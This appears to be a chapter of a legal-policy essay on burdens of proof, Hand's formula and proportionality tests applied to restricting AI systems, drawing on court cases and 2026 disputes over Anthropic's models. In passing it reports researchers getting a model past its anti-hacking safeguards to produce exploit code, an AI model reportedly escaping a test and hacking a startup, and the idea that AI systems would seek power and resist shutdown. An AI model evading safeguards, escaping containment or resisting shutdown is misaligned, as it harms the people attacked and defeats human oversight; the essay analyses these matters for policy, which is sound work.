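American law puts the burden of proof sometimes on the company and sometimes on the government. A company can't sell a new drug until it has shown the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. For industrial chemicals, the government long had to make the case for restrictions. Hardly anyone doubted that asbestos causes cancer when the Environmental Protection Agency banned nearly all products containing it in 1989, after ten years of work. But a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), partly because the agency hadn't shown that milder measures would be inadequate. In 2024, after Congress had changed the law, the agency banned the last type of asbestos still in use.

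The precautionary principle has weaker and stronger forms. The weaker form, which resembles the UN committee's, lets governments act without full scientific certainty, as the Rio Declaration of 1992 did for serious or irreversible environmental damage. This lowers the standard of proof but leaves the burden on the government. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, by a group of scientists and activists, takes the stronger form and puts the burden on whoever proposes the activity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including regulation. For example, if patients could die because AI was delayed, the people proposing the delay would also have to prove it harmless.

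The outcome also depends on what the government must prove. A government that must show a system will probably cause a catastrophe fails even if the risk is 49%. But if it only has to show that the system creates a 1% risk of catastrophe, good evidence of that risk could satisfy even a very strict court.

When a catastrophe would be unprecedented, the burden of proof is harder to meet for whichever side has it. The government has no past disasters to point to, and the developer can't prove much from their absence. If *n* independent trials all end safely, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the risk per trial is below about 3/*n*. A hundred safe training runs would therefore rule out risks above about 3% per run, and ruling out risks above one in a million would take about three million safe runs. This calculation also assumes that the next run is like the earlier ones, but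 developers usually intend it to produce something more capable.

### The gravity of the evil

One way to avoid demanding certainty is to let the size of a harm make up for its improbability. American courts tried this during the Cold War, after federal prosecutors charged Eugene Dennis and ten other Communist Party leaders with conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Judge Learned Hand upheld their convictions on appeal, writing that courts must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction on speech needed to avoid the danger. The Supreme Court affirmed six to two in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), and Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted Hand's formula in an opinion for four justices.

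In symbols, a restriction is justified if

*p* × *G* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *G* is its gravity and *C* is the cost of the restriction. Hand had used similar algebra in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner had been negligent. Barges sink fairly often, so a court can estimate *p*. The table shows what happens if the harm is the death of all 8 billion people, at the $10 million per life used earlier.

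| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Cost the formula would justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | $800 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $80 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | $80 million |

An official who saw a one-in-a-billion chance that a book would lead to human extinction could ban almost any book, since few are worth $80 million. The author could hardly prove the chance was smaller, because nobody can measure the difference between one in a billion and one in a trillion for something that has never happened.

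The author might reply that the book has a one-in-a-billion chance of containing an idea that *saves* everyone. That guess is just as hard to disprove, and the two guesses cancel out. Multiplying probability by harm is a sensible way to compare risks when people have some evidence about them, but not when somebody has made up the probability.

*Dennis* itself shows how little evidence the formula can require. Vinson thought Congress could act against an attempted revolution even if it was doomed from the start. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in dissent that nobody could say, on the evidence before the Court, that the defendants had the slightest chance of success.

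### Imminence and the last chance to act

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court unanimously reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of possible "revengeance" at a rally. The decision established the test mentioned earlier in connection with the murder manual, under which a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speech is intended and likely to cause imminent lawbreaking. The Court did not expressly overrule *Dennis*, but Hand's formula no longer decides such cases. A speaker doesn't lose protection just because the government can imagine a terrible enough result.

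The Court enforces the imminence requirement. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), it reversed the conviction of an antiwar protester who said, as police cleared a street, that the crowd would take it later. At worst, the Court said, he was advocating illegal action at some indefinite future time.

The *Brandenburg* test protects people who try to persuade others. Courts don't use it to decide whether someone may store dynamite, and a law against dangerous training runs would not normally have to meet it. If the test did apply, it would protect most AI developers, because they don't intend a catastrophe, it might be years away, and a 1% chance is not "likely". The question is whether lawmakers should adopt a similar standard anyway, as a safeguard against exaggerated fears.

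Requiring that danger be imminent is a good safeguard when waiting does little harm. Justice Louis Brandeis, like Mill, thought that people could use that time to answer a bad argument with more speech. If that fails, the police can still step in when the crowd starts to move. Waiting doesn't work for published model weights, because no government can recall them once it sees people misusing them.

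This problem also arises in the law of self-defense. Paul Robinson, a legal scholar, imagines a kidnapper who says he will kill his prisoner in a week and brings him food every morning. The prisoner could kill the kidnapper and escape any morning. If the law required the threat to be imminent, the prisoner would have to wait until the kidnapper came with a knife, when it might be too late. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft for American legislatures, instead requires force to be "immediately necessary".

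For AI, the government could similarly ask whether its last chance to prevent the harm is imminent, even if the harm is not. That chance comes just before publication if a developer publishes a model's weights. It may come much later if the company sells access instead, because the company can switch the service off, so the government has less reason to act early.

But Vinson made nearly the same argument in *Dennis* when he said the government need not wait until a coup is about to begin. Robinson's prisoner has the kidnapper's word that he will be killed, whereas the prosecutors of the Communist leaders relied heavily on the books the leaders taught from. A government that does not have to show that harm is imminent should therefore have to produce better evidence that the danger is real and that it could not stop the harm later.

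### Suing to stop a collider

Courts have heard claims that a scientific experiment could destroy the world. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva in 2008, a few people feared that its collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. They also feared that the collisions might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

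Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in March 2008, arguing that American agencies had helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider without the environmental review that federal law requires for major federal actions. The judge dismissed the case that September without deciding whether the collider was safe. The judge ruled that the American role was not a major federal action, because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control the project.

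In 2010 the Ninth Circuit rejected Wagner's appeal for a different reason. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show a credible threat of injury that the defendant caused and that the court could prevent. The judges held that a speculative fear was not enough. They added that the American government did not control the collider, and that the government's failure to write an environmental report would not cause the Earth's destruction.

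A German woman living in Zurich argued that Germany, as a member of CERN, which runs the collider, had a constitutional duty to protect her life by opposing the experiments. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take her case in February 2010. She had to give a coherent account of how a disaster could happen and engage with the scientific arguments against it, though she did not have to prove that one was likely. The court thought she had mainly expressed a general distrust of physics. It said she had to show a conceivable connection between the experiments and the damage, even if the damage she feared was the destruction of the Earth.

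This is a sensible answer to the problem with Hand's formula. A person who fears a catastrophe doesn't have to quantify it, but does have to explain how it could happen, however large it would be. The rule is hard for an outsider to meet, because the people best able to check a claim about particle physics often work in the field. Writing about the collider in 2009, the legal scholar Eric Johnson suggested that judges who can't assess the science can still ask whether the experts have reasoned reliably before and whether they have a stake in the result. AI companies have much more money at stake than the physicists did.

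CERN had a good reply to fears that its collider could destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays have been hitting the planet at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. Critics pointed out that particles from cosmic-ray collisions move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, while some from a collider might stay. Physicists answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop these particles and have also survived. There is no comparable natural evidence about the safety of advanced AI.

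### When the safety argument is wrong

Good arguments are sometimes wrong. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion, but it did, and the yield was 15 megatons, more than twice what they expected. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg use this example in "Probing the Improbable" (2010), which examines the collider debate. They point out that a safety argument gives the probability of disaster only *if the argument is sound*. The full probability is

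P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

where the vertical bar means "given that the argument is".

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they have made a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if they have, the total risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times their figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Lowering the calculated figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

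AI developers probably have to allow for a higher chance of error than physicists do, since their field is younger. Suppose a developer argues that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then about 0.5%, or 500 times the stated risk. A second argument that is just as likely to be flawed, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the total to about 0.05%. This is a good reason to ask a developer for several kinds of evidence, such as tests of what a model can do, security that limits what it can reach, and outside review.

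Arguments for danger can be mistaken too. If an argument gives a risk of 20%, but has a 50% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is only 0.1%, the overall risk is about 10%. Allowing for error halves this estimate, whereas it multiplied the developer's by 500. Very low estimates need much stronger support than middling ones, which is a fair reason to expect more proof from someone who says a system is almost perfectly safe.

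The formula's weak point is that somebody has to guess the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and a frightened critic could guess 50%. The German court's approach helps, because a flaw in that argument matters much more if critics can also describe how the system would cause the disaster.

### What experts estimate

Without a track record, governments often turn to expert opinion. In the largest recent exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to cause a catastrophe over the next five years. If nobody takes extra precautions, their average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. The highest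 published estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Even with practical precautions, the estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

These figures are alarming, but "catastrophe" here can mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy. At $10 million per life, the financial threshold is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the death threshold. The categories also overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of what experts believe and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies.

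Averages also hide disagreement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Months of argument did little to bring the groups' estimates closer. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that they tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power and avoid being switched off. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

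A 3% chance of extinction would justify extremely burdensome precautions under Hand's formula, and so would a 0.38% chance, but neither is "likely" in *Brandenburg*'s sense. The choice of legal standard can therefore matter more than forecasters' eightfold disagreement about the risk.

Saeri and colleagues also found that experts consider AI users and the public the most vulnerable to these risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for addressing them. This supports dividing the burden of proof. A developer could be required to produce evidence about its model, since nobody else has that evidence, while the government would still have to persuade a court that the evidence justifies a restriction.

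### Testing a national security claim

Governments can misuse claims about danger, and a court examined one such claim in 2026. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and said no military contractor could do business with it.

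Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in its favor on August 27. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond before punishing it.

Anthropic first had to prove that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. It could point to Hegseth's complaints about its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and to an official memo that cited its hostility in the press. The government then had to prove that it *would* have taken the same actions without that speech, not just that it *could* have.

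Lin gave the government some deference on national security but examined its evidence. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The stated risk was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company can't reach a model once the military has deployed it, and it conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only the government's claim that it couldn't trust the company.

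The government's behavior also weakened that claim. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would treat Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after it was signed, a senior official told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The judgment protected Anthropic's public criticism of the government but left the military free to buy from someone else. It did not decide whether AI models are speech. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) notes that the judgment also left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

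A second court was more sympathetic to that argument. The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a 2018 law, and the company challenged that exclusion in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial interference with military technology during a war. On September 25 it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, because Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also thought the Pentagon had acted because of the contract terms, not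 to punish Anthropic for supporting AI regulation.

Lin had given much less weight to the best-documented of these refusals. It involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court probably would. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier, temporary order had been on hold while both sides waited for the Washington court's ruling.

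The two courts treated uncertainty about AI differently. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the Washington hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and that she and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested its unpredictability helped justify the Pentagon's decision. Lin thought this couldn't justify singling out Anthropic, because every comparable model is a black box.

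A buyer may reasonably refuse a product it doesn't understand, but a government needs a better reason to stop a company from selling to anybody. Otherwise, the government could use the opacity of AI against any developer it disliked. If it does rely on opacity, it should have to apply the same rule to every model that is equally opaque and capable, including those of companies that have never criticized it.

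## Proportionality as a test for restrictions on AI

Even a government that can prove a danger may respond to it too harshly. Most constitutional courts outside the United States check for this with a *proportionality test*. When a law restricts a right, judges ask four questions:

1. Does the law have a legitimate aim?
2. Is it *suitable*, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim?
3. Is it *necessary*, or would a milder measure work just as well?
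4. Does it do enough good to justify what it costs the people it restricts?

### Where the test comes from

The proportionality test grew out of Prussian limits on police power in the late nineteenth century, and West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made it part of constitutional law in the 1950s. In a 1958 case, Bavaria had refused to license a new pharmacy because it thought the area already had enough. The court accepted that protecting public health was a legitimate aim, but it thought Bavaria could do so by regulating how pharmacists work, without keeping new ones out of the market.

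Canada's version of the proportionality test comes from *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Police had caught David Oakes with a small amount of hashish oil, and the law presumed that anyone who possessed a drug meant to sell it unless they proved otherwise. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed that stopping drug dealing was important enough to justify limiting a right. The law still failed the test, because having a little hashish oil is poor evidence of an intention to sell it. The court also held that the government must prove a limit on a right is justified.

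Article 52 of the EU Charter requires any limit on a right to have a basis in law, be necessary, and serve the general interest or protect other people's rights. The limit must also respect the "essence" of the right. A ban on all AI research might breach that last requirement, but a ban on only the largest training runs probably would not.

American judges usually begin by choosing a level of scrutiny, and that choice often decides the case.

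| | Proportionality | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny | Rational basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Legitimate (in Canada, "pressing and substantial") | Compelling | Important | Legitimate |
| Milder alternatives | Defeat the law if they work as well | Defeat the law if they work as well | Matter, but the law need not be the mildest | Don't matter |
| Separate final balance | Yes | No | No | No |

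An American court would probably apply only rational-basis review to a cap on the size of training runs. A German court would apply all four steps of the proportionality test, because the freedom to choose and practice an occupation covers running an AI company. Justice Stephen Breyer argued for something like proportionality in American law, but few of his colleagues adopted it.

### Alexy's weight formula

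The fourth step is the most controversial, because it seems to ask judges to weigh things that have no weight. The German legal philosopher Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, tries to show that they can do this rationally. His basic rule is that the more a law damages one right, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He expresses this as a formula:

Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) ÷ (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

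Here *i* is the right that the law restricts, such as a developer's freedom, and *j* is the competing right, such as other people's right to life.

- Iᵢ is how seriously the law interferes with the first right. Iⱼ is how seriously the second would suffer without the law. Each is light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4).
- Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the *abstract weights* of the two rights, meaning their importance apart from any particular case. Alexy uses the same scale for these.
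- Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. An assumption can be reliable (1), plausible (1/2) or merely not evidently false (1/4).
- Wᵢ,ⱼ is the *concrete weight* of the restricted right in this case. If it is above 1, the law fails. If it is below 1, the law passes. If it is exactly 1, the two sides tie and the legislature may decide.

Alexy's easiest example is a German law that made tobacco companies print health warnings. The law interferes only lightly with the companies and the danger to health is serious, so, other things being equal, the result is 1/4 and the law passes. The numbers only illustrate these judgments, which people have to defend in words.

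Now take a law that requires a license to release a very capable AI model. It interferes moderately with developers (2), and everyone knows that it does (1). Suppose the threat to life is serious (4) but the evidence for it is only "not evidently false" (1/4). If both rights have an abstract weight of 1,

(2 × 1 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1 × 1/4) = 2

and the law fails. If life has an abstract weight of 4,

(2 × 1 × 1) ÷ (4 × 4 × 1/4) = 1/2

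and it passes. The result depends on a number that nobody can look up. Alexy says that life has a higher abstract weight than general freedom of action, but he doesn't say how much higher. García-Yzaguirre (2026), in *Abstract Weight Revisited*, defends the idea of abstract weight against critics who doubt that anyone can identify it. Better evidence can also rescue the law. If the danger is plausible (1/2), the two sides tie even with equal abstract weights, and the legislature may require the license.

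The formula handles catastrophes badly because it gives the same score, 4, to a machine that might kill one worker and a model that might kill 8 billion people. Both count as "serious" threats to life. Alexy also offers a nine-grade scale that runs from 1 to 256, but one person's death would already score at or near the top. He thinks no one could make sense of finer scales, and asks what "seriously slightly moderate" could mean.

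The reliability scale also causes trouble because its lowest value is 1/4. With life weighted at 4, any serious threat to life that isn't evidently false scores at least 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4. If developers' freedom has an abstract weight of 1, the most they can score is also 4, so they can at best tie, even against a total ban based on a guess. Learned Hand's formula let an enormous harm make up for a tiny probability. Alexy's scale can still give a guess too much weight, even though it can't measure how enormous the harm is.

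### Nuclear reactors and modified crops

German judges have dealt with technological danger more flexibly. In 1972 West German authorities granted the first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The law allowed a license only if the operator took every precaution that current science and technology required, and a lower court thought parliament should have set more specific rules for something so dangerous.

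In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law. It said that the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and must be lower the worse the accident would be. Unlike Alexy's three grades, this sliding standard requires much more safety from a project that could kill everyone than from one that could kill a single worker.

The court did not demand absolute certainty, because that would prohibit almost any technology. Kersten (2012) explains in *A Farewell to Residual Risk?* that the court distinguished risks the state must prevent from "inescapable residual risks" that citizens have to tolerate. A risk counts as residual only if current knowledge rules out the harm for practical purposes. The court also said that the authorities may not grant a license if a precaution is scientifically necessary but not yet technically possible. In its 2010 order on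 the particle collider near Geneva, it added that current knowledge must completely rule out a disaster "of apocalyptic magnitude". A 1% chance that an AI system would kill everyone could hardly count as a residual risk under this standard.

Kalkar was nevertheless a victory for the reactor's supporters, though the reactor never went into operation. The judges thought that only the future would show whether breeder reactors were a good idea, and that politicians, not courts, should make such decisions and revise them if new dangers appeared. Courts would probably show the same deference to a legislature that restricted AI.

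The court made this clearer in 2010, when the state of Saxony-Anhalt challenged Germany's rules on genetically modified crops. The rules reviewed in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010) require farmers to tell a federal agency what they will grow, and where, at least three months before sowing. The agency publishes part of this information in a public register. Farmers may also have to compensate neighbors whose crops they contaminate. Saxony-Anhalt argued that the rules violated farmers' property and occupational freedom, deterred research, and showed vandals which fields to destroy.

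In *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld every rule. It counted informing the public as a legitimate aim in its own right and thought the police should deal with vandals. It also held that the legislature had a special duty of care, because scientists didn't yet know the long-term effects of genetic engineering and those effects might be irreversible.

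The precautionary principle allows restrictions despite uncertainty about a danger, whereas in Alexy's formula that uncertainty weakens the case for them. A judge could reconcile the two approaches by treating irreversible harm as more serious, so that the seriousness of the harm (Iⱼ) goes up even while the reliability of the evidence for it (Rⱼ) goes down. This reasoning would also apply to published model weights, because nobody can recall them.

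### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

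Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before the company could export either model anywhere or give access to any foreign national, including its own employees and people inside the United States. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared the models would reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

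Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license because of a risk of military-intelligence use. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department has often sent such "is informed" letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad.

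It is doubtful whether either power covered the order. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server and only an answer crosses the border. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the department's theory "a considerable stretch". Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, since some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology.

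The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration issued the order as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique that exposed minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Four members of Congress, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked Lutnick whether the dangerous ability was unique to these models and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix it first.

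Anthropic didn't sue over the order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The San Jose company, which makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. In a complaint filed on June 23, it called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond what Congress had authorized.

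On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he cited "significant progress" in the talks. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models. Legion then dropped its suit, so no court decided whether the order was legal.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to some future models and to report serious safeguard failures quickly. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

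### Taking the order through the four steps

A Canadian or European court would first have asked whether the order had a proper basis in law, and the order might have failed that test. An American court would have started there too.

The official aim was legitimate, since any government may try to keep hacking tools from hostile intelligence services. But a court might have doubted that this was the real aim. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities, and it was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's blacklist. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth also publicly celebrated the order.

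Whether the order was suitable depends on what the government feared. If it feared the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, the order achieved very little, because a Chinese spy could have found them with Kimi. If it feared that somebody would soon get past the safeguards to the model's full abilities, switching the model off clearly helped. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can exploit software better than all but the most skilled human experts.

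The order is weakest on necessity. A better filter solved the reported problem in less than three weeks. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to act, the government had more reason to step in, but that doesn't explain why it had to exclude every foreigner. The shutdown cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models for danger. It also locked out Anthropic's own foreign researchers, some of whom might have helped fix the problem. Lutnick could argue that spies would easily have evaded a ban limited to China and Russia by lying about where they live, but that doesn't justify excluding Anthropic's own staff.

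In the final balancing step, withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people looks like a serious interference (4), though a judge might call it moderate (2) because it lasted less than three weeks. If the threat was serious but supported only by the weakest kind of evidence, and the abstract weights are equal, the order scores 4 or 2 and fails. If the evidence was plausible and the interference moderate, the result is a tie.

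Whether a restriction is proportionate also depends on how long it lasts, which the formula doesn't show. An emergency shutdown may be reasonable for three days while engineers investigate, but unreasonable a month later if they have found little. The June order had no end date and no stated conditions for lifting it. Even when Lutnick eased it, he reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

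Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two congressmen introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked a technology startup.

### Disclosure, licensing and a ban on training

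The same test gives different answers for other restrictions. The table assumes a serious threat to life. It treats disclosure as a light interference, a pre-release license as a moderate one and a ban on large training runs as a serious one. A restriction passes if its score is 1 or less, so a tie counts as a pass.

| Evidence of danger | Abstract weight of life | Disclosure | License | Training ban |
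|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Plausible | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Not evidently false | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Plausible | 4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A disclosure duty passes in every row. Necessity is harder to establish, because a company could offer to report its secrets to a regulator in confidence instead of publishing them. Germany's crop register combines publication with confidentiality. It publishes what is growing and where, but keeps the farmer's name and address in a restricted part. A similar law for AI could publish a model's test results and keep confidential any details that would help attackers.

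A licensing requirement is suitable only if inspectors can recognize a dangerous model when they test it. Developers might propose liability as a milder measure, but liability works less well when the damage could bankrupt any company. Developers have a better argument against licensing small models, since the government could exempt them with little risk to anyone.

Justifying a *training ban* requires either better evidence or giving high weight to life. The ban would also be harder to defend as suitable if developers in other countries kept training the same systems, so a joint ban by several countries would be easier to justify. A pause would be easier to defend than a permanent ban. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, discuss whether governments could switch off future AI systems that had rights, and point out that human rights law already allows temporary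 restrictions on people, such as quarantine. A company can restart a postponed training run, though it may have lost customers and staff in the meantime.

### Whether balancing dissolves rights

Critics say judges cannot do what the fourth step requires. Justice Antonin Scalia compared one kind of balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Freedom of research and the risk of death have no common unit either. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas concluded that, without rational standards, judges weigh such things arbitrarily or by habit.

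Alexy replies that judges compare how much each interest matters under the constitution, which gives them a common point of view. He describes a German satirical magazine that called a paraplegic army officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court thought the first insult was part of a running joke about people's birth names and too mild to justify damages, which seriously restrict free expression. It found the second humiliating enough to justify them. People could disagree with either judgment, but the court gave reasons they can discuss.

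Alexy's method answers the charge that balancing is always arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the weights are objective. *Robert Alexy's balancing* objects that the method gives judges extensive control over the weights. The licensing example supports this objection, because a judge could approve or strike down the same law by changing one number. Writing the number down at least lets other people see where they disagree with the judge.

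In "Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?" (2009), the legal philosopher Stavros Tsakyrakis argued that balancing treats rights as interests that enough competing interests can outweigh. He criticized, for example, a 1994 decision in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld Austria's seizure of a film that offended Catholics. He thought the judges should have asked whether people have any right to be spared such offense, instead of weighing their feelings against the filmmaker's freedom.

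Kai Möller, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, replies that balancing can be less crude. It can simply mean considering every relevant moral reason, so a judge can give offended feelings little or no weight. This is a good answer for the film, but it helps less with AI, because the fear of dying in a catastrophe is a good reason for a restriction. Tsakyrakis's worry is serious here, since developers can never do better than a tie in Alexy's formula once life has a weight of 4. Judges who want to protect developers from restrictions based on imaginary dangers must therefore do so before the final balance, by demanding evidence and looking hard for milder measures.

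Grégoire Webber, who teaches law at Queen's University in Canada, argues in *The Negotiable Constitution* (2009) that balancing leaves people with rights that don't determine what they may do until a judge has weighed them. He wants legislatures to define rights more precisely, including their exceptions, much as specificationists do. AI companies would benefit because they could read the rules before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. But a legislature can define a right badly, or so narrowly that little of it remains, so someone has to be able to challenge the definition.

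Mattias Kumm, a legal theorist at New York University, thinks such challenges are the main purpose of proportionality. He compares judges to Socrates, who questioned powerful Athenians until they either gave good reasons for their beliefs or revealed that they had none. On this view, anyone whose freedom the government restricts is entitled to a justification that survives questioning, even if the restriction turns out to be right. Legion's lawyer made a similar complaint about the June order, saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.
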